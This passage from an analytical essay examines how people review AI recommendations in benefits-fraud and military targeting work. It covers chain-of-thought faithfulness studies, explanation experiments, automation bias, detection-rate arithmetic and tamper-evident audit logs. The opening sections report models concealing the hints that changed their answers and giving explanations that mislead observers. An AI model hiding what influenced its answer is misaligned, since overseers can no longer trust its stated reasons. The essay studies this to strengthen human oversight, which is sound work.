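In 2025, Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models mention the things that change their answers. As Young describes the study, they gave two reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without hints of six kinds, including an appeal to authority and a supposed answer key hidden in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a detailed explanation is not a sign that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

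Young extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7 per cent of those. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted it only weakly.

The higher figures don't prove that models have become more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this study, nearly twice its earlier result. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Marking the same answers by a second method raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent.

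The models acknowledged some influences in their reasoning much less often than others. They mentioned the hint in 79.4 per cent of cases when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9 per cent when it was presented as a professor's opinion, and 35.5 per cent when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer. If the same pattern holds in an office, a caseworker who adds "I think this one is a fraud" to a request could affect the recommendation without the stated reasons mentioning it.

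Users may also see only the final answer. In a cruder keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but the models were instructed to select exactly one answer, which may have encouraged brief replies without reasons. Either way, an interface that hides the chain of thought would also hide most of the acknowledgements.

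Asking the model afterwards how it reached a recommendation may not help much. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted text into models' reasoning and reliably changed their answers, but the models rarely acknowledged the influence when asked. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary questions without planted hints, although reasoning models generally did better than others.

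### Predicting the next recommendation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) are more favourable in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from fields such as health, business and ethics.

In a typical pair, a model first decided whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects. They made one prediction without the explanation and another with it. The researchers divided the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

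Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80 to 84 per cent, for example, the normalised gain is 4 of a possible 20 points, or 20 per cent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to about 37 per cent, so every model's explanations contained some useful information. They also helped more than explanations written by other models, including stronger ones. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. Their conclusion contradicts the view of Herrewijnen and colleagues that models have no access to their own decision process.

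For a user checking a single recommendation, the failures matter more than the average. Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. One failure involved a moral dilemma about a vehicle, in which four men would die if GPT-5.2 did nothing and four women would die if it swerved. It chose to do nothing, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. A user who saw only the first answer would have found the stated principle reasonable.

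A written reason can also be checked with the pairs of cases that testers use. If the stated reason for suspension is the income jump, the recommendation for the same household without the jump should normally differ. One trial would not be enough, because removing even a comma can change a language model's answer, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out.

### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

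Even a faithful explanation is of little use to the officer or caseworker if it doesn't help them tell good recommendations from bad ones. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people recruited online. Participants predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain amount. They all saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of cases, and some also saw a written explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

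The explanations did not significantly change participants' accuracy. Participants who read neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only its predictions. An exploratory analysis suggested that this didn't help because explanations increased how often people followed wrong predictions at least as much as how often they followed correct ones. The participants were not experts and had nothing serious at stake, so the result may not apply directly to officers or caseworkers. It does show that a reader's greater willingness to follow a recommendation is a poor measure of an explanation's value.

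Explanations can also leave people overconfident. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0 per cent of questions correctly by themselves, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence increased during the experiment, but the explanation did not make them any more accurate.

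These results fit the wider literature. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 27 articles. AI advice with an explanation improved people's accuracy by about half a standard deviation compared with no help, and by 0.09 of a standard deviation compared with the advice alone. The second improvement would move an average participant from the 50th to roughly the 54th percentile. When Haag left out the studies with a high risk of bias, it fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

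The type of explanation made little difference. Compared with AI advice alone, feature attribution had an effect of 0.11 and counterfactuals had an effect of −0.02, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Haag measured accuracy across good and bad advice together, so the meta-analysis doesn't show how often explanations helped people reject a wrong recommendation. Any such benefit was too small or too inconsistent to raise overall accuracy by much.

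*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) suggests that many experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. It re-analysed 74 studies that compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Where participants received explanations but never learned the correct answers, the combination did worse by 0.31 of a standard deviation. Where they received both explanations and correct answers, the combination did better by an estimated 0.3, though the true effect could have been zero or negative. Only 10 of the studies gave such feedback, and none randomly assigned it, so other differences between the studies may account for the pattern.

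If feedback matters, explanations are at a disadvantage in both running examples, because the officer may never learn who was in the building and the caseworker may hear about a mistake only if the household appeals. An agency could let staff practise on closed cases with known outcomes. An army could do the same with past target files, but only if someone had investigated what the targets really were.

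### Explanations that make an answer cheaper to check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer. They suggest the results were disappointing because most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer instead.

One example is an AI that claims there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can follow it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. A faulty path doesn't disprove the AI's claim, though, because another path may exist.

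Highlighting the text behind an AI's answer can let a reader verify the answer in one task but not in another. If an AI gives Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted biography, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. If it labels a film review favourable and highlights some praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest of the review, because the critic may have liked the effects but hated the film.

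Fok and Weld list 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. In five of them, the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better than either alone in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three the AI's advice and confidence scores produced the same benefit without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld themselves classified the explanations, after the studies had reported their results. An experiment that gave people verifiable and unverifiable explanations for the same task would be a stronger test.

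The thesis is useful for deciding what to put on the officer's and caseworker's screens.

| Shown with the recommendation | What the user can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking: income jump 37, new address 13, late form 7 | Whether the three facts are correct | Whether they indicate fraud |
| Bank record for the income jump | Whether it was a redundancy payment | Whether the household has other income |
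| Dated aerial image of the building | Whether the antennas are there, and how old the image is | Who is inside now |
| Itemised estimate: office, 6 people per 1,000 square metres, 500 square metres affected, three deaths | The type of building, the area and the arithmetic | Whether the usual density applies at this hour |

An officer who knows that the building is a shop can correct the first entry in the itemised estimate and redo the sum, which isn't possible with the bare figure of three. The ranking is less helpful because the caseworker has nothing to compare the 37 with. It can direct the caseworker to the bank record, but the verification comes from checking that record.

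A second maze example shows why explaining one option is rarely enough. Suppose the maze has three exits and the AI names the one with the shortest route. Fok and Weld predict that drawing only the route to that exit would not help much, since a person can't tell whether the other routes are longer, but that drawing the shortest route to each exit would help. Similarly, the officer needs harm estimates for noon, dusk and night to check that the proposed hour is the least harmful, and each estimate must be itemised for the officer to check it properly.

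None of this makes proportionality verifiable. Fok and Weld's thesis applies best to questions with a demonstrably correct answer, and they recognise that some tasks call for judgement instead. An itemised estimate still helps, because the officer can spend the available time judging proportionality, with less doubt about the underlying facts.

Fok and Weld also argue that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. If an explanation points the caseworker to a bank record that proves undeclared wages, that record is proof no matter how the system produced the score. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly recommend treating a model's reasons as arguments for people to evaluate, but they insist that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

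Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. The caseworker can act on the bank record because it is independent evidence. But an agency that wants to know whether the tool will treat the next thousand households properly needs to know what actually determines its scores. Feature attribution may be more useful to the agency than to the caseworker. The agency could run it on all 6,700 flagged households and might find, for example, that many scores depend on recent changes of address. It could then ask whether moving house has anything to do with fraud. Affected people may also have a legal right to an explanation, which can help them contest a decision.

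### People's reasons are unreliable too

Critics may object that this holds software to a higher standard than people. Fok and Weld cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's argument that people often reach an answer by fast intuition and then construct a slower justification for it. Such a justification is unfaithful by the definition above. The proportionality experiments partly support the objection, because the lawyers' verdicts on targeted killings varied strongly with their politics, which few lawyers would cite in a legal opinion. If the authorities accept an officer's reasons without proof that those reasons caused the decision, it seems unfair to reject a model's reasons for lacking the same proof.

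Investigators can question both people and software. They can ask an officer which reports he or she had, compare the answers with other witnesses' accounts and look for contradictions. They can question software more thoroughly in some ways, because a tester can give a model the same case a hundred times with one fact changed, whereas an officer would remember the first version. The model's answers to direct questions about why it made a recommendation deserve less trust, since they are newly generated text and may omit what influenced the recommendation.

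Responsibility is a stronger ground for treating people and language models differently. An officer who approves an unlawful strike can face discipline or prosecution, and a caseworker who ignores clear evidence may lose their job, so both have a reason to check the facts before they decide. A language model faces no such consequences. Its developer may, but the developer did not read the household's file or decide to strike the building.

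The objection is right that sincerity proves little, whether the reasons come from the officer or the model. Both sets of reasons need to be checked against the image, the intelligence report and the harm estimate. But holding the officer responsible helps only if the officer has their own reasons to give. If an investigator asks why three deaths were acceptable and the officer can only repeat the paragraph on the screen, the investigator will learn nothing beyond what the software wrote.

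## What a human reviewer can catch

The officer and the caseworker can still stop a wrong recommendation before it harms anyone. Much of their job is to find false positives, such as honest households that the benefits tool flags. The share of false positives that a reviewer finds, which Wolf calls the *detection rate*, depends heavily on what the reviewer looks at.

### Two ways to check a recommendation

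A reviewer can apply what Wolf calls a *plausibility test* by looking at the proposal and some of the data behind it and judging whether the proposal seems right. The caseworker opens the file, sees a jump in income, a new address and a late form, and agrees that the household looks suspicious. Wolf thinks people are unlikely to have time during military operations to retrace a complex system's whole calculation, so the test relies on general judgement or even gut feeling. How well it works probably depends on the reviewer's time, training and working hours, and on how easy the system is to understand.

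In an *independent check*, the reviewer brings in information the system has not used. The caseworker phones the household and learns about the redundancy payment. The officer asks a patrol whether anyone still works in the building.

The facts that misled the software often mislead a reviewer who reads the same file, so an independent check can add more. For example, a redundancy payment in the file looks like a hidden wage to both. A plausibility test will find an income with an extra zero, but it will seldom reveal that a true fact has an innocent explanation, because the explanation isn't in the file.

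One example comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a September 2026 hearing of the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. Military Times reports that the commission opened with the story of Nick Ellison, an American squad leader in Kirkuk in 2004. Ellison came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car to celebrate their brother's wedding. They looked like attackers, but he caught the eye of one of them, saw panic, and ordered his soldiers to hold fire.

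Sometimes the missing fact is easy to find. On the first day of the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. American military investigators said US forces had probably fired it. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval installation. Amnesty International found from satellite images that the school had been inside the compound until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Pentagon has not released its findings, and nobody has publicly established whether AI helped select the target. If a target file still showed the old compound, a reviewer could have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, but a web search could have revealed the error because the school had its own website.

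An independent check catches only the kinds of error it tests for. Wolf's example is the reported check that Lavender's targets were male, which could not reveal that a man was a civilian. Reviewers can also get the new fact wrong, or reject a real target because of it. Wolf therefore treats the extra check as a precaution that carries a military disadvantage and that the law is more likely to require when the system produces many false positives.

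### What review does to 6,700 flags

The benefits tool flagged 6,700 households, of which 4,900 were honest and 1,800 fraudulent. Suppose a caseworker reads every file, correctly clears 40 per cent of the honest households and wrongly clears 10 per cent of the fraudulent ones. That leaves 2,940 honest and 1,620 fraudulent households still flagged. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, rises from 27 to about 36 per cent, so honest households still make up nearly two-thirds of those that lose their payments.

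In general, if T is the number of correct flags, F the number of false ones, d the detection rate and w the share of correct flags that the reviewer wrongly rejects:

Precision after review = T(1 − w) / [T(1 − w) + F(1 − d)]

| Review | Honest households left | Frauds left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,900 | 1,800 | 27% |
| Reads the file: d = 40%, w = 10% | 2,940 | 1,620 | 36% |
| Telephones the household: d = 80%, w = 5% | 980 | 1,710 | 64% |
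| Rejects 32% of flags at random | 3,332 | 1,224 | 27% |

The figures for the telephone call are also invented, but they show how much a better source of information could help. Even so, more than a third of the remaining households would be honest. A caseworker who wrongly cleared 10 per cent of the frauds would have to catch more than 96 per cent of the false positives to reach 90 per cent precision.

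The last row matters to anyone who supervises reviewers. The caseworker who reads the files rejects 2,140 flags, or 32 per cent. A colleague who rejected the same number at random would look equally diligent in the statistics but would not improve precision. Review improves precision only if the reviewer rejects false flags more often than correct ones, and an agency can't tell from the rejection rate alone whether this is happening.

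Time is the other constraint. At 20 seconds a case, 6,700 files take about 37 hours, or one caseworker's working week. At 20 minutes a case, they take 2,233 hours, or about 60 weeks. If the short review gets the same results as reading the file, and the long review the same results as telephoning, the agency spends 2,196 more hours to protect 1,960 more honest households. That is about 67 minutes of staff time per household, which seems a modest amount of time to avoid taking a family's rent money by mistake.

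### Following the software and ignoring it

Reviewers don't always use the information they have. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation with too little checking. It can lead a caseworker to suspend an honest household because the tool recommended it (an error of commission) or to overlook an obvious fraud because the tool didn't flag it (an error of omission). The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, leads people to reject good advice because it comes from software.

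Trusting an automated system too much or too little can be deadly. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, add that the organisation had routinely defaulted to the automated settings. In 1988, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected this output under extreme stress and shot the aircraft down.

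Horowitz and Kahn studied who is prone to which mistake in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to identify aircraft in a national security scenario with advice from a person or an AI system. The researchers varied how they described the adviser's competence and testing, and asked participants about their knowledge of and experience with AI.

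People with the least background in AI were slightly more likely to be averse to its advice. Those with a little background were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and how the adviser's competence was described also had effects. A label such as "94.9 per cent accurate" on the benefits tool could therefore influence a caseworker's reviews.

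Kahn and colleagues gave the same experiment to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They thought cadets might rely on software more than civilians do because cadets expect to fight at high speed, or less because their training covers AI and they know mistakes could kill people. Participants first identified the target themselves, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The 236 cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education.

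This is encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that training caused the difference. The cadets volunteered, and 293 of the 529 whom the course director contacted did not complete the survey. The comparison group came from nine countries, so nationality may also have affected the results. The survey took a median of 12 minutes and involved no real target or queue of further cases.

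Nearly 60 states have endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce automation bias. A short course may not be enough. Horowitz and Kahn found that the bias was strongest among people who knew a little about AI, and a one-day introduction could move an officer who knew nothing into that group. However, their survey compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course.

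### Why reviewers miss rare errors

People may review a reliable system less well than an unreliable one. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the software was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Part of the reason may be that following up doubts about a reliable system seldom turns up an error. Suppose the caseworker doubts 40 per cent of false flags and 10 per cent of correct ones. With the present tool, 1,960 of the 2,140 doubts (92 per cent) are justified. Now suppose a better tool makes 6,700 flags, of which only 67 are false. The caseworker doubts roughly 27 of the false flags and 663 of the correct ones, so only 4 per cent of the doubts are justified. A sensible person who follows up 25 doubts and finds one error may stop checking, and then all 67 errors go through.

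The caseworker's detection rate has fallen from 40 per cent to zero, but the better tool still harms fewer honest households, 67 compared with 2,940. An organisation should therefore want accurate software even if it makes reviewers complacent. But it can't estimate the remaining harm by combining the tool's low error rate with the detection rate that reviewers achieved with a worse tool.

Persuasive software may cause a similar problem. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, a language model argued for an answer that was right only half the time, and a judge decided whether to believe it. Judges agreed with stronger models more often, so they became less accurate as the models improved. This setup forces the model to argue for wrong answers, which a decision-support system would not normally do. However, such a system may also argue persuasively for a mistaken recommendation.

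### Twenty minutes of research

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more time helps people review a language model's answers when they know that it is right most of the time but not always. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what a person already believes, including a belief that the software is probably right.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. Participants first answered alone, then questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and could revise their answer. They spent about seven minutes on each question. The model's initial answer was right for three of each person's four questions.

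Participants were right 55 per cent of the time on their own and 71 per cent after talking to the model. They would have scored 75 per cent by accepting the model's initial answer every time.

The published figures also give a rough detection rate of 37.5 per cent, lower than the 50 per cent expected from coin tosses. The model was wrong once for each of the 192 participants, and in 72 of those cases the participant ended with the right answer. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, or about a fifth of the 192, participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by probing it in different ways, or did both. Participants also abandoned roughly 18 per cent of the model's correct answers, which is why they did worse overall than the model.

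The second experiment gave people more time and access to outside sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 a question. They read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75 per cent of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. Their final answers were right 74 per cent of the time, so they must have abandoned about as many correct answers as they fixed wrong ones. Doing the research also made them more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

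These participants generally lacked the expertise to judge the answers, and the models date from 2023, so an experienced caseworker might do better with a benefits file. But the results undermine the assumption that 20 minutes of checking must be much more useful than 20 seconds. The telephone call in the benefits example helps because the household has information that the tool lacks. The longer review would achieve little if the caseworker spent it rereading the file.

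Recchia and colleagues found some support for this in data from an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. On factual questions, participants did worse when they exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. They probably gave their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't, so they succeeded by knowing things the model didn't rather than by cross-examining it well.

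A larger analysis supports this. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI when the AI was better.

### Weighing after the answer has appeared

The experiments so far used questions with a right answer, but proportionality requires a judgement. One legal argument is that software recommendations interfere with that judgement even when nobody can prove them wrong.

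Suppose the officer's tool rates a strike "82 per cent likely to be proportionate" by comparing it with patterns in past cases. The legal test depends on the facts of this particular strike: who is in the building, whether any of them are taking a direct part in the fighting, and what destroying it would contribute to the operation. Producing a single figure also requires measuring lives and military gains in a common unit. And the commander is legally expected to take the value of those lives seriously, which a statistical match cannot do.

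On this argument, an officer who reads the 82 per cent first asks whether there is a good enough reason to depart from it, rather than whether three deaths would be excessive. The officer may never do the weighing that the law requires, and may not notice the omission. A tool that supplies only information can have a similar but milder effect, because it selects which facts the officer sees, and the officer may be unable to tell how much weight they deserve. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which the software determines which options a commander considers. A reviewer who rejects bad proposals will still not find an option that the software left out, such as the evening strike.

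Psychologists call the influence of an initial number on later judgments *anchoring*. De Wijze and colleagues' casualty experiment tested for anchoring and other irrelevant influences, and found academics more susceptible than officers. Recchia and colleagues' first experiment found a related shift in belief. After talking to the model, participants raised the odds they gave its initial answer about 4.5-fold on average when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong. They had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but still came to think the wrong ones more likely than they had before.

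Neither experiment tested officers who had received a machine's assessment of proportionality, so the size of any effect there is unknown. Defenders of such tools can also argue that commanders have always taken advice. A legal adviser who says "this looks fine" may anchor an officer just as firmly, and the adviser's politics may influence the advice. In both cases, the commander is free to disagree and remains legally responsible.

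An officer can treat a dated image or an itemised casualty estimate as one input and still do the weighing. A verdict on proportionality is harder to treat as one input because it is presented as the result of that weighing. The safest design would leave out the verdict and show the facts the officer needs to reach one.

### Judging before seeing the advice

An organisation could ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the recommendation. The caseworker would read the file, write "probably a redundancy payment, send a letter", and only then see the score of 87. Recchia and colleagues mention that other researchers have proposed delaying the system's prediction as one remedy for confirmation bias.

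The evidence that judging first works by itself is weak. In both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, participants stated their own view before seeing the model's advice and still did no better than the model. No comparison group saw the advice first, so judging first may have helped a little, but it did not stop people from deferring.

If an agency keeps the judgements a reviewer makes before and after seeing an AI's score, a supervisor can look for signs that the reviewer is deferring to the score. Suppose a caseworker changes 300 judgements after seeing the score, and new information supports only 20 of the changes. The other 280 suggest deference, which a list of approvals would not show. The method is more limited in military targeting, because the software may have found the building in the first place, but the officer could still assess the image and the expected harm before seeing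 the match score.

There is slightly better evidence for a related idea, showing reviewers the case against the recommendation. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, half the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. They were right more often than the other half when the model's initial answer was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Overall accuracy was 73 per cent with the arguments and 69 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance.

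### A second reviewer

If two caseworkers each catch 40 per cent of the false positives independently, and either can clear a household, together they catch 64 per cent, but they also wrongly clear 19 per cent of the frauds. Of the 6,700 flags, 1,764 false and 1,458 correct ones remain, so precision rises to 45 per cent.

But the two caseworkers' judgements will rarely be independent. If both read the same file, they are likely to draw the same wrong conclusion from a misleading income figure. If their judgements are always identical, the second review adds nothing and precision stays at 36 per cent. Each caseworker may also take less care because the other reviews the same case.

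Giving the second reviewer different information or a different question should reduce the overlap. One caseworker could read the file while the other calls the household. Under British targeting doctrine, as War on the Rocks describes it, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. For example, a lawful strike might kill a commander who is secretly discussing a ceasefire, and the policy adviser is more likely to know about the talks.

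War on the Rocks also proposes using AI as a "red team" that continuously tests targeting recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria, since it could review more proposals than any human team. In the nearest test, Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, similar help did not improve scores. Half the freelancers also received questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Experts thought that, where the answer was wrong, at least one of the questions was likely to point research in a helpful direction, but the participants who received them scored 73 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the others. A red team with access to different data might do better because it could provide independent information.

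### Planted errors

An agency can estimate its detection rate by mixing cases with known answers into the caseworkers' queue. Suppose it plants 100 files of honest households that the tool would flag, and the caseworkers clear 40. The detection rate is about 40 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points. The agency should also plant known frauds, because otherwise a caseworker who clears everybody would get a perfect score.

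Planting errors in case files measures how often reviewers catch them. It may also improve detection, because reviewers who regularly meet mistakes have more reason to look for them. Lyell and Coiera's finding about software of varying accuracy fits this idea. If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the measured rate will be too high, so closed cases that the tool got wrong would make better tests than invented cases with an obvious flaw.

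An army would have to be more careful, because a planted false target that a reviewer missed on a live system could lead to a real strike. It could plant errors in exercises instead, as long as the exercises run at the pace of a real operation. At the September 2026 hearing, the Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn asked for tests under realistic time pressure that also examine whether operators can interrupt the system.

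### Fewer recommendations

The surest way to give each case more time is to flag fewer cases. If the benefits agency raises the tool's threshold from 80 to 95, the tool flags 1,490 households, of which 490 are honest. Even without review, those 490 are far fewer than the 2,940 honest households still flagged after the caseworker read all 6,700 files. But the agency then pursues 1,000 frauds instead of 1,620.

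Reviewing the 1,490 flags for 20 minutes each would take 497 hours, or about 13 weeks for one caseworker. If the telephone call worked as well as before, 98 honest households and 950 fraudulent ones would remain flagged, and precision would be 91 per cent. Neither changing the threshold nor making an independent check could achieve this result alone.

Reviewers can instead keep the same volume and choose which cases to check closely. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or the system's known weaknesses. The finding comes from workshops on screen design and describes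 how the experts experienced the work, not how many errors they caught.

If the benefits agency's reviewers concentrated on borderline cases, they would check the 5,210 households that score between 80 and 95, about 85 per cent of which are honest. That is a sensible use of time, but the 490 honest households with higher scores would get no review.

Military volumes can be much higher. War on the Rocks cites a widely reported rate of 1,000 strikes in 24 hours in the war with Iran and calculates that this leaves about 86 seconds per decision. That is the time available if one person or team takes all the decisions in turn. Ten teams working in parallel would have over 14 minutes per decision. A commander can therefore allow more time for review by adding teams or ordering fewer strikes, though the extra teams need enough experience to use that time.

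### The power to refuse

A reviewer who finds an error prevents harm only if the organisation acts on the finding. If the caseworker catches 40 per cent of the false positives but a manager reverses half of those corrections, the effective detection rate is 20 per cent, and 3,920 honest households lose their payments instead of 2,940. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can create an "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

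Faas and colleagues adopt Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for an effective overseer. The person must have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct, and the intention to do the job properly. An exhausted officer fails the third condition, and a caseworker whose bonus depends on the number of suspensions may fail the fourth. Good intentions don't make up for missing knowledge. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, telling participants about a possible £6 bonus for good questioning strategies did not significantly change their accuracy.

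Mysyshyn told the September hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation, and cited Ukraine as a case where AI has cut decision times from hours to minutes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said this speed makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised meaningful judgement before a strike.

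The Pentagon says people remain in charge of the use of force. Its 2023 directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The witnesses' testimony is consistent with this, because a system can let an officer exercise judgement even when the officer has no time to do so. The directive concerns weapons, while much of the testimony was about software that influences a decision before anyone fires. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy calls for redesigning military workflows around current AI capabilities, which could reduce the time for review or, if commanders chose, protect it.

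Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment cautioned the commission against blaming AI for every problem. He said it can help verify intelligence and detect changes in images, and that people decide before the software runs how much civilian harm to accept. He wanted the Pentagon to collect data from operations and check afterwards whether its systems had identified targets correctly. The Pentagon could also use such data to assess reviewers if it recorded how long each one spent on a proposal, what information they added and how often a superior overruled a refusal.

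## What audit logs record and what they leave out

An organisation that wants to assess its reviewers can keep an *audit log*, a time-stamped record of a system's inputs, versions, outputs and user actions. Investigators can later use the log to examine decisions that nobody had time to examine when they were approved.

### One strike, field by field

Suppose the officer approves the noon strike on the suspected command post. A fairly complete log entry might look like this:

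| Field | Entry 212 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources and age | Aerial image, 26 days; phone signals, 3 hours; building register, 4 years | Whether the building's use has changed since |
| Model version | 4.2 | How its errors differ from those of 4.1 |
| Match score | 0.9 | How often earlier scores of 0.9 proved wrong |
| Harm estimate | 3 civilian deaths (office, 6 people per 1,000 square metres, 500 square metres) | Whether the usual density applied at noon |
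| Alternatives displayed | None | Whether anyone considered the evening elsewhere |
| Viewing time | 20 seconds | Whether the officer read the screen, or already knew the case |
| Action | Approved | Whether the officer felt free to refuse |
| Stated reason | "Valid target, civilian harm acceptable" | What the officer weighed against the harm |
| Observed result | 7 civilian deaths, from a hospital list, entered 9 days later | Whether the list is complete, and whether all seven were civilians |

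The software can fill in every row down to the viewing time. The officer enters the action and the reason, and the last row stays empty until someone finds out who died. The log has no row for the military advantage because the tool never received that information. The army could add that row and require the officer to complete it.

Such an entry is more useful for disproving a person's account than for confirming it. If the officer later claims to have compared noon with the evening on this screen, the word "None" shows that the claim is false. If the row had listed three times of day, an investigator would know only that the software displayed them, and the officer might still have ignored two.

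### How chained hashes expose tampering

Entry 212 records a prediction of three deaths, but seven people died, so somebody might want to change the estimate. A *hash* is a code that a program calculates from a piece of text. In a chained log, the program calculates each hash from the new entry and the previous hash.

In a simplified version, the program calculates each entry's code by multiplying the previous code by 7, adding the new harm estimate and keeping the last two digits. If the code before entry 212 was 10, the estimate of 3 gives 7 × 10 + 3 = 73. The last column shows the codes if somebody raises that estimate to 7.

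| Entry | Harm estimate | Original code | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 212 | 3, later altered to 7 | 73 | 77 |
| 213 | 5 | 16 | 44 |
| 214 | 2 | 14 | 10 |

Altering one entry changes the codes that follow. Real logs use a hash function such as SHA-256, written H below, so that the code for entry i is:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

The toy rule has only 100 possible codes, so a forger could easily find a different entry with the same code. Nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-256.

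A forger who controls the whole log can still recalculate every code after the altered entry and make the log look consistent. To guard against this, the organisation should regularly deposit its latest code with somebody it does not control. If a court registry received the code 14 on the evening of the strikes, a log that now produces 10 has changed since then. Without the deposited code, somebody could also delete the last few entries, and the log would appear to end earlier.

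These methods protect an entry only after somebody has written it. If planners enter "office" for a building they know to be a shop, the program still gives the false entry a valid code. If officers arrange a strike by telephone, the log has no entry for it and the chain has no gap. An auditor would have to look for unlogged strikes in other records, such as the depot's count of bombs sent out.

### Five hundred approvals and no refusals

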